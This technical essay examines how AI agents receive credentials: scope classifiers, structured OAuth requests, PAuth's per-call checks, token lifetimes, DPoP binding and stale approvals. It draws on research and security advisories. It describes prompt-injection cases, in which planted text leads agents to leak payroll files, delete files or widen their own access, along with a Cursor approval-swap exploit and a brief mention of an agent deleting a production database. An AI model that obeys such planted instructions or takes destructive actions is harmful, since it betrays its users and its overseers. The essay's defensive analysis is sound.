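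But Vault can only remove an account if it can reach the database. According to HashiCorp's *Troubleshoot irrevocable leases*, Vault stops trying after six failed attempts and marks the lease as irrevocable. If the network between Vault and the database has failed but the agent can still connect, the account may keep working. Some databases let the administrator set an expiry time on the account itself, which gives some protection when Vault can't remove the account.

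An operator can force Vault to drop an irrevocable lease. This deletes Vault's record even if the account still exists, and HashiCorp warns that Vault's records can then differ from the accounts in the database. Any leftover account is a standing permission that Vault no longer lists. To find it, an administrator has to compare the database's list of users with Vault's leases.

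## How does the issuer decide what a task needs?

When a user writes "fix the failing build", the issuer has to turn those words into a list of permitted operations, which sets the credential's scope. The task fails if the scope is too narrow, but a misled agent can do more harm if it is too wide.

### Why a request is not yet a list of permissions

Nobody knows every step of a task when it starts. The build might fail because of a typo in the code, an outdated library, or a mistake in the file that defines the automated run. Each repair needs different permissions, and the agent learns which repair to make only after reading the logs.

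A task can also have several workable plans. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe an assistant that prepares a report from approved records. It can process those records locally, or it can retrieve a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. An issuer that sees only the second plan may find that the plan needs every permission it lists, and still grant more than the task needs. Zhou and Zhang would have the agent look first for an adequate plan that fits the access it already has:

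```
permissions the plan requires ⊆ permissions already granted
```

The agent would ask for more authority only if it couldn't find a plan that needs less. An issuer can refuse an intrusive plan, but the agent has to come up with a better one, and training may help it do so. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to choose authority that suits the task. Its excess-authority errors fell by 6.99 percentage points in a 400-task study. They offer this training as a complement to permission checks.

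The issuer can also decide in two stages. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising limited exploration first. For the build, the issuer would give the agent a token to read logs and code, then decide on write access once the agent has found the cause. The issuer would have more information for the second decision, but by then the agent may have read text written by strangers.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) argues that ordinary language alone is an incomplete way to set permissions, and proposes converting it into structured rules that people can review. Methods differ in how precise the result is. Suppose the user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase bank account:

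| Method | What the agent can then do |
|---|---|
| Fixed role | Everything the user's role allows, including payments |
| Classifier that reads the task | Read balances and make payments, of any amount to anyone |
| Structured request | Pay Citi an amount, or up to a limit, set in advance |
| Check on the exact operation | Pay Citi exactly a quarter of the balance that Citi reports |

### Fixed roles and a classifier

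No wording of a task can change a fixed role, but the role has to cover everything a department does.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measures how much a classifier adds. It uses 600 task prompts from Noyan's earlier *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, set in six departments of an invented company. Each prompt is labeled with the fewest permissions the task needs, from a list of 15 that includes reading a database and sending email outside the company. Noyan used 500 prompts for training and 100 for testing.

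The system grants a permission only if the department's role allows it, the classifier predicts that the task needs it, and no rule forbids combining it with the task's other permissions. One rule, for example, stops most departments from reading a database and sending web requests in the same task. The classifier gives a confidence value for each permission, and riskier permissions need a higher value.

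Noyan compared two models as the classifier. RoBERTa-large is a small language model with 355 million parameters, which took about 14 minutes to train for this job. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a much larger general-purpose model, which received six examples in its prompt. At the paper's canonical settings, they made opposite mistakes:

| | RoBERTa-large | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that got at least one permission they didn't need | 23% | 42% |
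| Tasks that lost at least one permission they needed | 21% | 11% |

Before the experiments, Noyan set two requirements for real deployment. The share of tasks missing a needed permission had to be below 10%, and precision had to be at least 0.90. Precision is the share of granted permissions that tasks needed, averaged over the permission types. No configuration met both requirements. RoBERTa-large reached a precision of 0.941 at its strictest setting, but 27% of tasks were missing a permission they needed. Haiku's most permissive setting reduced that share to 10%, but its precision was only 0.697.

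### What the 84.4% figure measures

The paper's headline result uses a different measure. Each permission has a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk, and all 15 together weigh 31. The score is the share of that weight which the system withholds from the agent:

```
score = weight of withheld permissions / 31
```

Compared with giving every agent all 15 permissions, role limits alone withheld an average of 8.65 points per task, or 27.9% of the total weight. Adding the classifier raised this to 26.15 points, or 84.4%. Giving every agent all permissions is an easy baseline to beat. Role limits alone are a fairer one, and the classifier still removed 78.3% of the weight they had left.

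The score is flawed because wrongful denials also raise it. A system that refused every permission would score 100%. For example, in the paper, the classifier alone scored 84.2%, and the role limits added the last 0.2 points only by blocking permissions that two tasks needed.

Noyan acknowledges the problem and says to read the score together with the rate of wrongful denials. The settings that produced the 84.4% score denied a needed permission in 23% of tasks. The paper's figures imply that needed permissions weigh at least 4.3 points per task, so a perfect classifier would score about 86% at most. The score therefore barely distinguishes a perfect classifier from one that denies a needed permission in almost a quarter of tasks.

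Noyan blames the remaining errors mostly on the list of permissions. The "Read the database" permission covers both harmless statistics and customer records, and it accounted for 34% of the risk from unneeded grants. Splitting this permission by sensitivity would probably reduce that risk. The split is less likely to fix the wrongful denials, which were spread almost evenly over twelve permissions. The test set was also small, and its prompts came from the same six departments as the training set, so RoBERTa-large may have learned each department's patterns more than how to identify what a task needs.

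### Tasks that need several tools

*Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar check in the authorization server. A trusted proxy records the user's prompt before the agent receives it. When the agent requests tools, a language model compares each one with that prompt, and the server grants access only to those that match.

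The researchers tested the check with GPT-4o on tasks they built from the tools of 12 real MCP servers. The model approved 99% of valid requests when a task needed one tool, but only 57% when it needed three. Because a task usually fails if any one of its tools is missing, the combined effect of these errors raised the wrongful denial rate for three-tool tasks to 78%.

Much of the difficulty came from how people phrase requests. On a second dataset, whose tasks often spell out each action, the model still approved 86% of valid requests for three-tool tasks. The other tasks only implied which tools they needed, as real requests often do. Models newer than GPT-4o would probably do better, but some requests don't contain enough information for any model to infer the tools.

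### Structured requests

Even a perfect classifier can only choose from the permissions on its list. If the list says "make payments", the classifier can't specify an amount. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, a standard also known as RFC 9396, let a client describe the access it wants in detail. Here is a shortened version of their payment example:

```
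{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "instructedAmount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "123.50" },
  "creditorName": "Merchant A"
}
```

The authorization server can show the user the amount and the recipient, and the bank's API then helps enforce them. The server must refuse any request with an unknown type or field, so an agent can't invent a permission.

In this format, an entry that lists "read" and "write" alongside "contacts" and "photos" permits all four combinations, so a client that only wants to read contacts and write photos has to send two entries. Each API also defines its own fields, so there is no standard way to tell whether one request asks for more than another. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, points out that the standard doesn't tell clients how to discover what each type of entry requires. The developers of a banking app can read the bank's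 documentation beforehand, but an agent may be using the service for the first time.

In *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual proposal to the IETF, the client submits a goal, the resources it needs, any limits and an end date. The authorization server derives structured permissions from these, and a person approves the result. Every later token can contain all or some of the approved permissions, but no others.

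In McGuinness's example, an agent has to reconcile the invoices for one quarter and post adjustments under $500. The server derives one permission to read invoices issued in that quarter and another to write ledger entries of up to $500. Nobody has to list the invoices in advance, because the first permission covers any invoice issued in that quarter. This works well when the steps aren't known beforehand, but the $500 limit applies to each entry, and the proposal leaves limits on the total to a companion document. Without a limit on the total, a misled agent could post a hundred entries of $499.

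McGuinness also recommends that the client propose specific permissions for the server to narrow. The server may instead derive permissions from free text, but McGuinness calls this the "most semantically fraught option". Two servers may interpret the same text differently.

### PAuth: checking the exact operation

A structured request needs its values in advance. In the Citi example, the agent doesn't know the amount until Citi reports the balance. *Beyond OAuth* proposes a system called PAuth for such cases. The user approves the task once, and each service then checks every call against it. If the balance is $400, this works as follows:

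1. The user signs the text of the task, so the agent can't alter it. The signed text goes to both Citi and Chase.
2. At each bank, a language model translates the task into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The bank never runs this program.
3. Ordinary software extracts the call that the bank should expect. At Chase, this is a transfer from the user to Citi of "Citi's reported balance divided by 4". *Beyond OAuth* calls this description an *NL slice* (NL stands for natural language).
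4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $400 in a signed *envelope*, which records both the value and the call that produced it.
5. The agent asks Chase to transfer $100 to Citi and attaches the envelope.
6. Chase checks Citi's signature, divides 400 by 4, and compares the result and the recipient with the request. They match, so the payment goes through.

If the agent requests $101, or sends $100 to anyone else, Chase asks the user about that specific payment. The agent can't change the amount by lying about the balance, because it can't forge Citi's signature. The protection comes from limiting permission to one exact operation and deciding at the moment of the call whether to grant it.

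The researchers tested PAuth on AuthBench, a benchmark they built from an existing set of simulated agent tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work, plus new shopping tasks. AuthBench has 100 legitimate tasks and 634 adversarial calls, which change an amount or recipient, use a tool the task doesn't need, or skip a condition such as a spending limit. PAuth accepted all 100 tasks and blocked all 634 calls. When a call is blocked, the service asks the user about it, so a careless user could still approve it.

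### What PAuth assumes

The perfect score depends on unambiguous tasks. The researchers had rewritten many of the original tasks to add missing details. For example, one original task asks the agent to invite a new colleague to the "necessary channels" and to find the details in a message. The rewritten version gives the colleague's name, email address and two channels. With the original wording, only 71 of the 100 tasks ran without a question to the user.

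Some tasks can't be rewritten this way. When a value depends on a model's judgment, PAuth marks it with a placeholder that no actual value can match, so the service always asks the user. For example, the request "fix the build" contains no formula for the code that will repair it. PAuth therefore suits payments and bookings much better than programming or writing.

It also assumes *careful users*, who read every task before they sign it. This is more realistic than expecting them to check every call, since 26 of the tasks involve at least five calls. But the agent may rewrite a vague task before the user signs it, and the user then has to check the details the agent added.

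The approach also assumes that servers run their own language model and translate the task correctly. GPT-4.1 correctly translated all 100 rewritten tasks, and three other models correctly translated the subsets the researchers tried. *Beyond OAuth* argues that a wrong translation would almost always block a legitimate call rather than allow an attack, because it is very unlikely to match an attacker's account number by chance. That is convincing for attacks, but less so for honest misreadings. If the agent and the bank use similar models, both may misunderstand a request in the same way, and the check will pass.

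Every participating service has to adopt the system and sees the full text of the task, so Chase learns how the user calculated the payment as well as its amount. A company can instead run a trusted proxy that does the checking and holds ordinary OAuth tokens for the services. The services then need no changes, but an attacker who takes over the proxy can use those tokens.

### Are finer scopes enough?

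*Beyond OAuth* argues that finer scopes can't solve the problem. Amounts and recipients combine in too many ways to define a scope for each, and some values don't exist until the task is under way. A limit doesn't express the user's intention either, because a $500 cap would let an agent pay $499 when the user asked for $100. Structured requests can state the exact amount, but the paper argues that the user would then have to approve every call separately.

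McGuinness's proposal shows that one approval can cover many calls if the permissions contain limits, although it can't hold the agent to an exact calculated amount. McGuinness says limits set in advance are not enough for consequential actions and recommends a further check when the agent acts. Surapani and colleagues want the decision made at each tool call.

A token can also permit more than the user approved. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but issues a token that permits sending mail without those limits. The mail service checks the token properly and delivers the summary to Bob. To prevent this, either the token has to carry the limits in a form the service enforces, or something has to check the message before it reaches the service.

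Narrow scopes are enough when the harm would come from access the task doesn't need. A token limited to one public repository would have stopped the attack on GitHub users, without any check on individual calls. Permitted payments and emails can still do harm if the amount or recipient is wrong, so a service has to check those values. Narrow scopes still help there, because an agent without a payment credential can't make a wrong payment even if the check fails.

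### When an attacker influences the task description

The classifier, the structured request and PAuth all start from a description of the task, so an attacker who can change that description can also change the scope.

If the application lets the model describe the task, a stranger can plant an issue that gets the model to add the user's private repositories to the description. Even a classifier that works perfectly will then grant access to them, because the task as described needs it.

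Noyan concedes that the classifier will grant too much when it receives a poisoned description. All 600 prompts were legitimate, so the evaluation doesn't measure how easily an attacker could cause this. If an attacker gets the classifier to approve everything, only the role limits and the rules against risky combinations remain. The role limits alone withheld 27.9% of the weighted permissions, rather than 84.4%.

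The combination rules add little. Applied to the role limits alone, they removed a further 11.5% to 13.6% of the weighted permissions in three departments and nothing in the other three. They also blocked between 6% and 31% of legitimate tasks in the three departments they affected. Most of those tasks needed only one permission from a forbidden pair, but the role contained both, and the rule removed the one the task needed. Noyan suggests applying the rules only when an agent tries to use both permissions, but has not tested this.

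El Helou and colleagues take the task description from the user through their proxy, and PAuth relies on the user's signature, so text that the agent reads later can't change the description. The risk of such tampering favours deciding early, before the agent has opened anything an attacker could have written, but the issuer then has the least information about what the task will require.

The defence weakens when the user's request points to outside content. In one *Beyond OAuth* example, a user asks the agent to email a report to the third address in a contacts file. To avoid a question later, the agent looks up the address, adds it to the task and highlights it for the user to confirm. A hijacked agent could insert the attacker's address instead, and the user would have to notice the substitution. Sub-agents raise a similar problem because their task descriptions come from another agent,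 which may already have read planted text. El Helou and colleagues leave open how to preserve the original user's request along a chain of agents.

Zhou and Zhang propose recording what each source is allowed to decide. If the user has permitted sending a report to a partner company's contact, the company directory can establish that the contact is Alice. A retrieved document can't add Bob as a recipient, even if it contains an instruction to send him a copy. This rule is still needed when the format of a source's answer is limited, because a source that can only answer "yes" or "no" can still cause a leak if the question is whether a confidential draft may be published.

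The issuer could accept the build log as evidence of which file in web-shop is broken. It would need the user's approval to add a second repository, and would not accept a stranger's issue as a reason to do so.

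## How much harm do narrower and shorter-lived credentials prevent?

A misled agent can request something harmful even when its credential has the right scope, but the service will refuse any request outside that scope. One experiment measured how much harm this prevents. Arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much harm a shorter credential lifetime prevents.

### The same request under four conditions

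Comparing credentials fairly is hard because a language model may respond differently each time. Suppose an agent with a broad token deletes a file, and the same agent with a narrow token happens not to try. The narrow token then looks safer, though it stopped nothing. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, avoided this problem by recording the model's request once and replaying it under each kind of authorization.

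The experiment has 128 scenarios, divided equally among files, calendars, mail and payments. In each one, a user gives the agent a task, and the content it retrieves contains an attacker's instruction. For example, a user asks for a summary of the file inventory.csv, and planted text tells the agent to read payroll.csv and include its contents in the answer. Other instructions tell the agent to delete a file, send an email to the attacker or share a calendar. Each run goes as follows:

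1. The model reads the task and chooses a call that retrieves the content.
2. The model receives the content, including the attacker's instruction.
3. The model chooses its next call, and the test software records the action, the resource and the arguments.
4. The software submits that call under each of four conditions, restoring the service to the same state each time.
5. If the service refuses the call, the model sees the refusal and makes one more decision.

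| Condition | What the service checks |
|---|---|
| Broad token | Signature, audience, task and expiry, with no limit on actions or resources |
| Scoped token | The same, plus a list of permitted actions and resources |
| Sender-constrained token | The same as for the scoped token, plus proof that the caller has a private key |
| External policy engine | The scoped limits, which a separate program called Open Policy Agent evaluates |

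Five small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, went through every scenario ten times:

| Model | Valid decisions | Calls outside the task's scope | Executed with the broad token | Executed under each other condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,280 | 636 | 454 (35.5%) | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,280 | 522 | 484 (37.8%) | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,267 | 629 | 465 (36.7%) | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,277 | 154 | 133 (10.4%) | 0 |
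| Qwen3 4B | 1,270 | 113 | 113 (8.9%) | 0 |

The models made 2,054 calls outside the task's scope, and the service executed 1,649 of them with the broad token. The other 405 failed even with that token; one, for example, was a request for a calendar that didn't exist. Without the broad token for comparison, those 405 calls would have looked like ones the narrower scope had blocked.

The zeros are expected because, as Hagverdiyev says, a service that correctly checks each call against a list of permitted actions and resources will refuse everything else. The rates for the broad token are more informative, because they show how often there was a harmful call that a narrower scope could have stopped. In one control run with no planted instruction, Llama 3.2 still made a harmful call that the broad token allowed, so the attacker did not cause all of them.

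The rates also depend heavily on the model. Hagverdiyev tried two larger hosted models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.3, and neither made a call outside the scope in 487 valid decisions, so the experiment can't show how much a narrow scope would protect an agent that uses them. The planted instructions were simple, and a more skilful attack might have worked on these models too.

### What happened after a refusal

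A refusal prevents the harmful call, but the user also wants the task done. After a call with the scoped token was refused, Qwen3 continued safely in all 113 cases, Gemma in 595 of 636, and Mistral in only 83 of 154. No model carried out a harmful call at this stage.

"Safely" is a lenient standard here. A model passed if it made a permitted call that succeeded or made no call at all, so giving up counted as a success. The main study did not check final answers, so we don't know how many users would have received the summary they asked for.

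The service refused none of the 2,463 permitted calls. This is a good result for enforcement, but Hagverdiyev supplied the correct scope for every scenario in advance, whereas a real issuer has to work it out. At the settings that produced its headline score, Noyan's classifier withheld a needed permission in 23% of tasks. An agent given such a scope would be refused calls it needed, which could not happen in this experiment.

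The checks added little delay:

| Condition | Median time per request, across models |
|---|---|
| Broad token | 2.00 to 2.10 milliseconds |
| Scoped token | 1.85 to 2.03 milliseconds |
| Sender-constrained token | 1.31 to 1.76 milliseconds |
| External policy engine | 14.41 to 24.42 milliseconds |

The sender-constrained token looks fastest because the service checks its scope first and can refuse a call without verifying the proof. These times come from one machine and exclude the time to issue a credential. Even the policy engine's 24 milliseconds would be hard to notice next to the time a model takes to respond.

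### A smaller test on AgentDojo

Hagverdiyev also ran a small test on AgentDojo, a public benchmark that scores whether an attack succeeds and whether the agent completes the user's task. The test used Llama 3.2 3B on three banking tasks and three calendar tasks. With planted instructions, the attack succeeded in 11 of 24 runs under a broad policy and in none of 24 under a scoped one.

The agent completed the task in 5 of 24 attacked runs under the broad policy and 6 of 24 under the scoped one. Without an attack, it completed 9 of 24 under each. The narrower scope did not appear to make the agent less useful, but the agent failed most runs under both policies. A third of all runs ended because the model produced an invalid decision, and in many attacked runs the agent never reached the planted text. The experiment used only six hand-picked tasks, so it is weak evidence about usefulness, but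 it does show the same kind of scope check working in a second environment.

### Attacks inside the scope

The main study counts a call as harmful only if two things are true:

```
harmful execution = the call is outside the task's scope
                    AND the service executes it
```

This definition doesn't count harm from attacks that stay inside the scope, so the zeros don't mean that a scoped agent is harmless. Scoped credentials would not block a planted instruction to add malicious code to a repository that the assistant is allowed to change.

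Repeated actions cause a similar problem. During development, Hagverdiyev saw an agent make the same legitimate payment twice. The scope allowed this because it specified the payment but not how many times the agent could make it. Such repeats are probably not rare, since Xu and colleagues found that agents often repeat a request when they are unsure whether it worked. Even when an agent had only handed the task over or restarted, it proposed the action again in 24% of runs.

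The experiment also doesn't show whether shorter lifetimes prevent harm. Both tokens had expiry times, and the harmful calls succeeded because they were made before the broad token expired. A broad token that lasted only one minute would have allowed the same calls if they were made within that minute.

### How long a stolen token lasts

Lifetime matters most after a theft. If a thief is equally likely to copy a token at any point in its life, then:

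```
average time left = lifetime / 2
chance that at least t minutes are left = 1 - t / lifetime
```

A one-hour token stolen at a random moment during its lifetime has 30 minutes left on average. A thief who can watch new tokens arrive gets almost the full hour from each one, while a token found in last week's logs has already expired.

Thirty minutes can be enough for an attacker to take over a cloud account. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes a November 2025 attack in which the intruder went from first access to full administrator rights in a company's AWS account in about eight minutes. A one-hour token stolen at a random point in its lifetime has an 87% chance of staying valid for at least eight more minutes. The chance is 20% for a ten-minute token and zero for a five-minute token.

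Palo Alto Networks' *Adversaries leverage AI to accelerate attacks, exploiting identity weakness and enterprise complexity* gives a slower figure of 72 minutes from first access to data theft in the fastest attacks it studied. That is longer than a one-hour token lasts, but both figures cover whole intrusions. A thief who already has a token for the right data needs only enough time to download it. An attacker who becomes an administrator can create new credentials, so the original token's expiry hardly matters.

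A key without an expiry date works until someone revokes it, which may take years. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) used nine snapshots of the web to trace working API credentials that websites had exposed by mistake. These credentials stayed publicly accessible for 12 months on average, and the number still exposed fell by only 10% in the first month. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, reports that 64% of the valid secrets it detected in 2022 still worked four years later.

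Twelve months is about 17,500 times as long as 30 minutes. The comparison is rough, because a thief may never find an exposed key, and a key can stop working while it is still on a web page. But it shows the main advantage of a short lifetime, which is that a leaked token stops working even if nobody notices the leak. A short lifetime does much less against a thief who uses the token immediately.

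### Measuring exposure in the build-fix task

Scope and lifetime can be combined into one number by multiplying the amount of access an agent has by how long it has it. Suppose read access to one repository counts as 1 unit and write access as 3, the weights Parkinson and colleagues use in an illustration. An agent with standing read and write access to 50 repositories then holds 50 × (1 + 3) = 200 units. Over the 1,440 minutes in a day, that comes to 288,000 unit-minutes.

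To fix the build, the agent needs to read one repository for 12 minutes and write to it for the last 6. That is 12 × 1 + 6 × 3 = 30 unit-minutes. Other arrangements fall in between:

| Access to code | Calculation | Unit-minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Read and write, 50 repositories, all day | 200 × 1,440 | 288,000 |
| Read and write, one repository, all day | 4 × 1,440 | 5,760 |
| 50 repositories, only for the minutes needed | 50 × 30 | 1,500 |
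| Read and write, one repository, for one hour | 4 × 60 | 240 |
| One repository, only for the minutes needed | 12 × 1 + 6 × 3 | 30 |

Narrowing the access to one repository cuts the total by a factor of 50, and limiting it to the minutes needed cuts it by a further factor of 192, for a combined factor of 9,600. An agent that fixed 20 builds a day would use 600 unit-minutes, which is still only 1/480 of the total for standing access.

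The one-hour row shows what GitHub's installation tokens allow if nobody revokes them early. Its value is eight times the minimum, partly because the agent gets write access before it knows what to change and partly because the token outlasts the task.

### Why harm doesn't fall as far as exposure

The agent with 30 unit-minutes is not necessarily 9,600 times safer. Parkinson and colleagues note that capping such a total limits exposure rather than harm, since a disclosure can happen in seconds. Destructive actions can be just as fast, and the agent at PocketOS deleted the production database in nine seconds. An attacker who can read 48 private repositories for ten minutes may be able to copy all of them, in which case access for the rest of the day adds many unit-minutes but leaves little more to take.

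Shortening the period of access reduces the chance that an attacker can use it. If an attack comes at a random time of day and succeeds at once, write access that exists for six minutes that day will be available in only 0.4% of cases. This is a reasonable model of an intruder who breaks into the user's machine overnight, but a poor model of prompt injection, because the planted text reaches the agent while it is working, which is when it has the credential. If the assistant reads the repository's issues for clues about the broken build, an attacker's instruction in one of them can arrive during the six minutes of write access.

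Narrowing scope is more dependable than shortening lifetime, since an agent that can't reach a repository can't leak it, however long the attack lasts. But harm doesn't fall in proportion to the number of repositories either. If one of the 50 contains the company's cloud keys, removing access to the other 49 leaves most of the danger in place. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the weights reflect what an operation can change but ignore how confidential the data is.

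The repository in the build-fix task is public, so reading it reveals nothing new. The danger comes from writing to it, because malicious code that the agent adds during those six minutes stays there after the token expires. Unit-minutes are useful for comparing how much unnecessary access two arrangements leave open, but they don't predict damage.

### Binding a token to a private key

A sender-constrained token limits who can use it. In OAuth, one way to create such a token is DPoP, which Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define in the standard known as RFC 9449. For the coding assistant, it works like this:

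1. The assistant's application creates a private key and a matching public key.
2. When it requests a token, it sends a short statement called a proof, which contains the public key and a signature made with the private key.
3. The authorization server ties the token to a fingerprint of that public key.
4. The application signs a new proof for every request it makes with the token.
5. The service checks the signature, compares the public key with the fingerprint, and checks that the proof matches the request.

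The main part of a proof looks like this, with a simple name in place of a web address:

```
{
  "jti": "p-3071",
  "htm": "GET",
  "htu": "example-code-host/web-shop/issues",
  "iat": 1796461260,
  "ath": "<fingerprint of the access token>"
}
```

A DPoP proof contains the request's HTTP method (htm) and URL (htu), the time the proof was created (iat), a unique ID for the proof (jti), and a hash of the access token it accompanies (ath).

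A thief who copies only the token can't sign a proof, so the service refuses the request. Stealing a proof as well helps little, because the proof works only for the same type of request at the same address, and services should accept it for no more than a few seconds or minutes. A service that records each proof's serial number can also reject a second use, although this is difficult when many machines share the work. Hagverdiyev's implementation passed all eight of its tests, including attempts to use a stolen token without its key and to reuse a proof.

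DPoP also helps when a client sends its token to a malicious server. The server can't use that token at another service, because the accompanying proof contains the malicious server's address. A correct audience check prevents this too, but Fett and colleagues say that audience restrictions have proved too cumbersome in many deployments. Neither method limits what the malicious server does with its own downstream token, for which it has the key.

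### Where the binding fails

The protection depends largely on where the application keeps the private key. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a 2025 attack in which malicious versions of Nx, a tool for software developers, collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines. If the private key had been in a file beside the token, the attack could have taken both. Secure hardware can prevent anyone from copying the key, but malicious code inside the application can still use the key to sign requests while the application is online.

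That code can also sign proofs dated in the future and send them to the attacker for later use. A service can prevent this by requiring every proof to include an unpredictable value it recently chose. Where services don't do this, Fett and colleagues advise against long-lived tokens. Each proof names one token and becomes useless when that token expires, so a short lifetime limits how long the attacker can use stored proofs.

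The service also has to support DPoP. Otherwise, it will probably accept the token as an ordinary bearer token, which a thief can use without a key.

None of this stops a misled agent, because the application signs whatever call the model chooses. If a planted issue leads the assistant to read a private repository, the request arrives with a valid proof from the right key. *AI Identity* notes that DPoP controls who holds a token but not which actions the token permits. Ganesan proposes keeping an agent's keys in hardware, controlled by a separate program that the model can't reach. This design, which has not been fully built, would make keys much harder to steal, but injected text could still lead the agent to misuse any service it is allowed to use.

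The sender-constrained token in Hagverdiyev's experiment stopped every counted attack because it had the same narrow scope as the scoped token. The experiment did not test a sender-constrained token with broad scope. Such a token would presumably have allowed the same 1,649 harmful calls as the broad bearer token, since the rightful holder made all those calls.

### Which property helps against which threat

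Between them, the experiment and the arithmetic cover every property except the time of decision, because Hagverdiyev fixed every scope before the run began. Deciding later helps if the decision uses new information, such as the exact amount of a payment, which is how PAuth caught altered payments in its tests. A later decision can also account for changes that an expiry time misses. For example, Surapani and colleagues note that a token may still be valid after its task is complete.

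The table assumes that services check every property correctly. A token's audience, which is separate from these four properties, also prevents an intermediary from using a client's token at another service.

| Property | Stolen credential | Misled agent | Malicious intermediary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Limits what the thief can reach | Blocks calls outside the scope, but not harmful calls inside it | Limits what it can do with each credential it holds |
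| Lifetime | Ends the thief's access, after 30 minutes on average for a one-hour token | Prevents misuse after expiry, but helps little during the task | Ends its access once it stops receiving new tokens |
| Binding to a holder | Makes a copied token useless unless the thief can also use the private key | No effect, because the rightful holder makes the call | Stops it from using a client's token elsewhere, but not from misusing its own |
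| Time of decision | No effect after the token is issued, unless something also checks each call | Gives the issuer or service a chance to refuse, if the attacker can't alter the information it relies on | A check on each call can refuse requests that don't match what the user approved |

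## Can a permission be out of date by the time it is used?

An agent can act without permission even if the issuer made the right decision, because something can change between the decision and the action. Suppose the user approves a deployment of web-shop at 09:00, and the assistant starts preparing it with a token that lasts until 10:00. At 09:20 the user spots a problem and withdraws the approval. If nothing connects the approval to the token, the token still works, and the deployment goes ahead at 09:30 and passes every check.

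A permission can be out of date if a program checks a fact and the fact changes before the program acts on it. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Agents are prone to it because they may wait for a model, a slow tool or a person between the check and the action. Someone can rewrite a script after the user has approved it, or redirect a link to another folder. A web page can also change between an agent's plan and its click. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes this last flaw as common in open-source browser agents. Binding the token to a holder doesn't help, because the problem is when the decision is made.

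### Three clocks

| Clock | Starts when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Token lifetime | The issuer creates the token | The expiry time arrives, or someone revokes the token |
| Task lifetime | The user makes the request | The agent finishes or gives up |
| Validity of the approval | A person or policy agrees to the action | Someone withdraws it, or a fact it relied on changes |

Only the token's end time is known in advance, so the token, the task and the reason for access rarely end together. A one-hour token for a 12-minute build fix, for example, stays valid for 48 minutes after the fix is done unless the issuer revokes it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running between requests, found almost no research on retiring a token once the reason for it has lapsed.

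The opposite mismatch, a credential that expires before the job ends, stops legitimate work. GitLab's *Composite-identity OAuth token TTL is shorter than the DAP workload timeout* describes agents whose tokens last one hour in jobs that may run for two. Git operations start to fail about an hour into a long job, and the error looks like an intermittent fault. Jobs that pause for human input, a safeguard, are the most likely to fail because the token's time keeps running while the agent waits for an answer.

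GitLab's developers list three options: refreshing the token during the job, limiting jobs to an hour, or issuing a separate Git credential that lasts as long as the job. If they build a refresh mechanism, the security team would rather keep the token's lifetime short than extend it. That seems right, although a refresh only helps with stale approvals if the issuer checks each time whether the task still has permission.

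A system may also refresh a token for some actions but not others. In *Cursor Cloud GitHub Auth Broken After Token Expiration*, a user of the coding tool Cursor could not push changes even after logging in to GitHub again. Cursor refreshed its GitHub token when the agent acted but not when the user typed commands, so an hour after the agent's last activity, Git was still using an expired token.

Some tasks last far longer than an access token reasonably should. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* gives the example of an agent that sets up a new employee's equipment, accounts and benefits over days or weeks. It proposes a lasting identity for the agent and a way to ask the responsible person for approval while other work continues, but concedes that this identity would be a valuable target for attackers.

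An expired credential doesn't necessarily cancel the commands waiting for it. *Nexus* (2026) describes tests on an Android emulator that replaced a device's token while a command was queued. None of the six commands ran until the device got a new token, and then all six resumed. Each command had its own 120-second limit, which is sensible because a new token could otherwise allow a command to run when nobody wants it any more.

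Approvals can have time limits too. AI Squared's *September 2026* (2026) describes a product in which a "once" approval expires after five minutes. An "always" approval lasts for the session, but ends early if the person who gave it loses the necessary permission.

### Seventeen flawed approvals

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 security advisories about approvals in three agent products: OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. The vendors had fixed every flaw. In five cases, an approval survived a change that should have ended it:

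| Product | What someone approved | What the product ran |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | A command that runs script.sh | The same file with different contents |
| OpenClaw | A command | Another program, after a change to the list of folders the system searches |
| OpenClaw | A working directory | A different directory, after someone redirected a link |
| OpenClaw | An action that then waited in a queue | The same action, after the operator had tightened the policy |
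| Cursor | A configuration entry for an MCP server | The entry's command, after someone had edited it |

*CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) shows how an attacker could exploit the Cursor flaw. The attacker adds a harmless command to a shared repository and waits for a colleague to approve it. The attacker then replaces it with a malicious one, which runs without a prompt each time the colleague opens the project. Cursor had tied the approval to the entry's name instead of its contents. Since July 2025, any edit, even an added space, triggers a new prompt.

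In the other 12 cases, nothing had changed, but the approval didn't cover what the product did. For example, OSV's *GHSA-6x2m-hqfw-hvpj* (2026) describes an OpenClaw approval for one machine that also worked on another. Checking such an approval more often would not help, because it was never out of date. The check has to establish whether the exact action is within the approval's scope.

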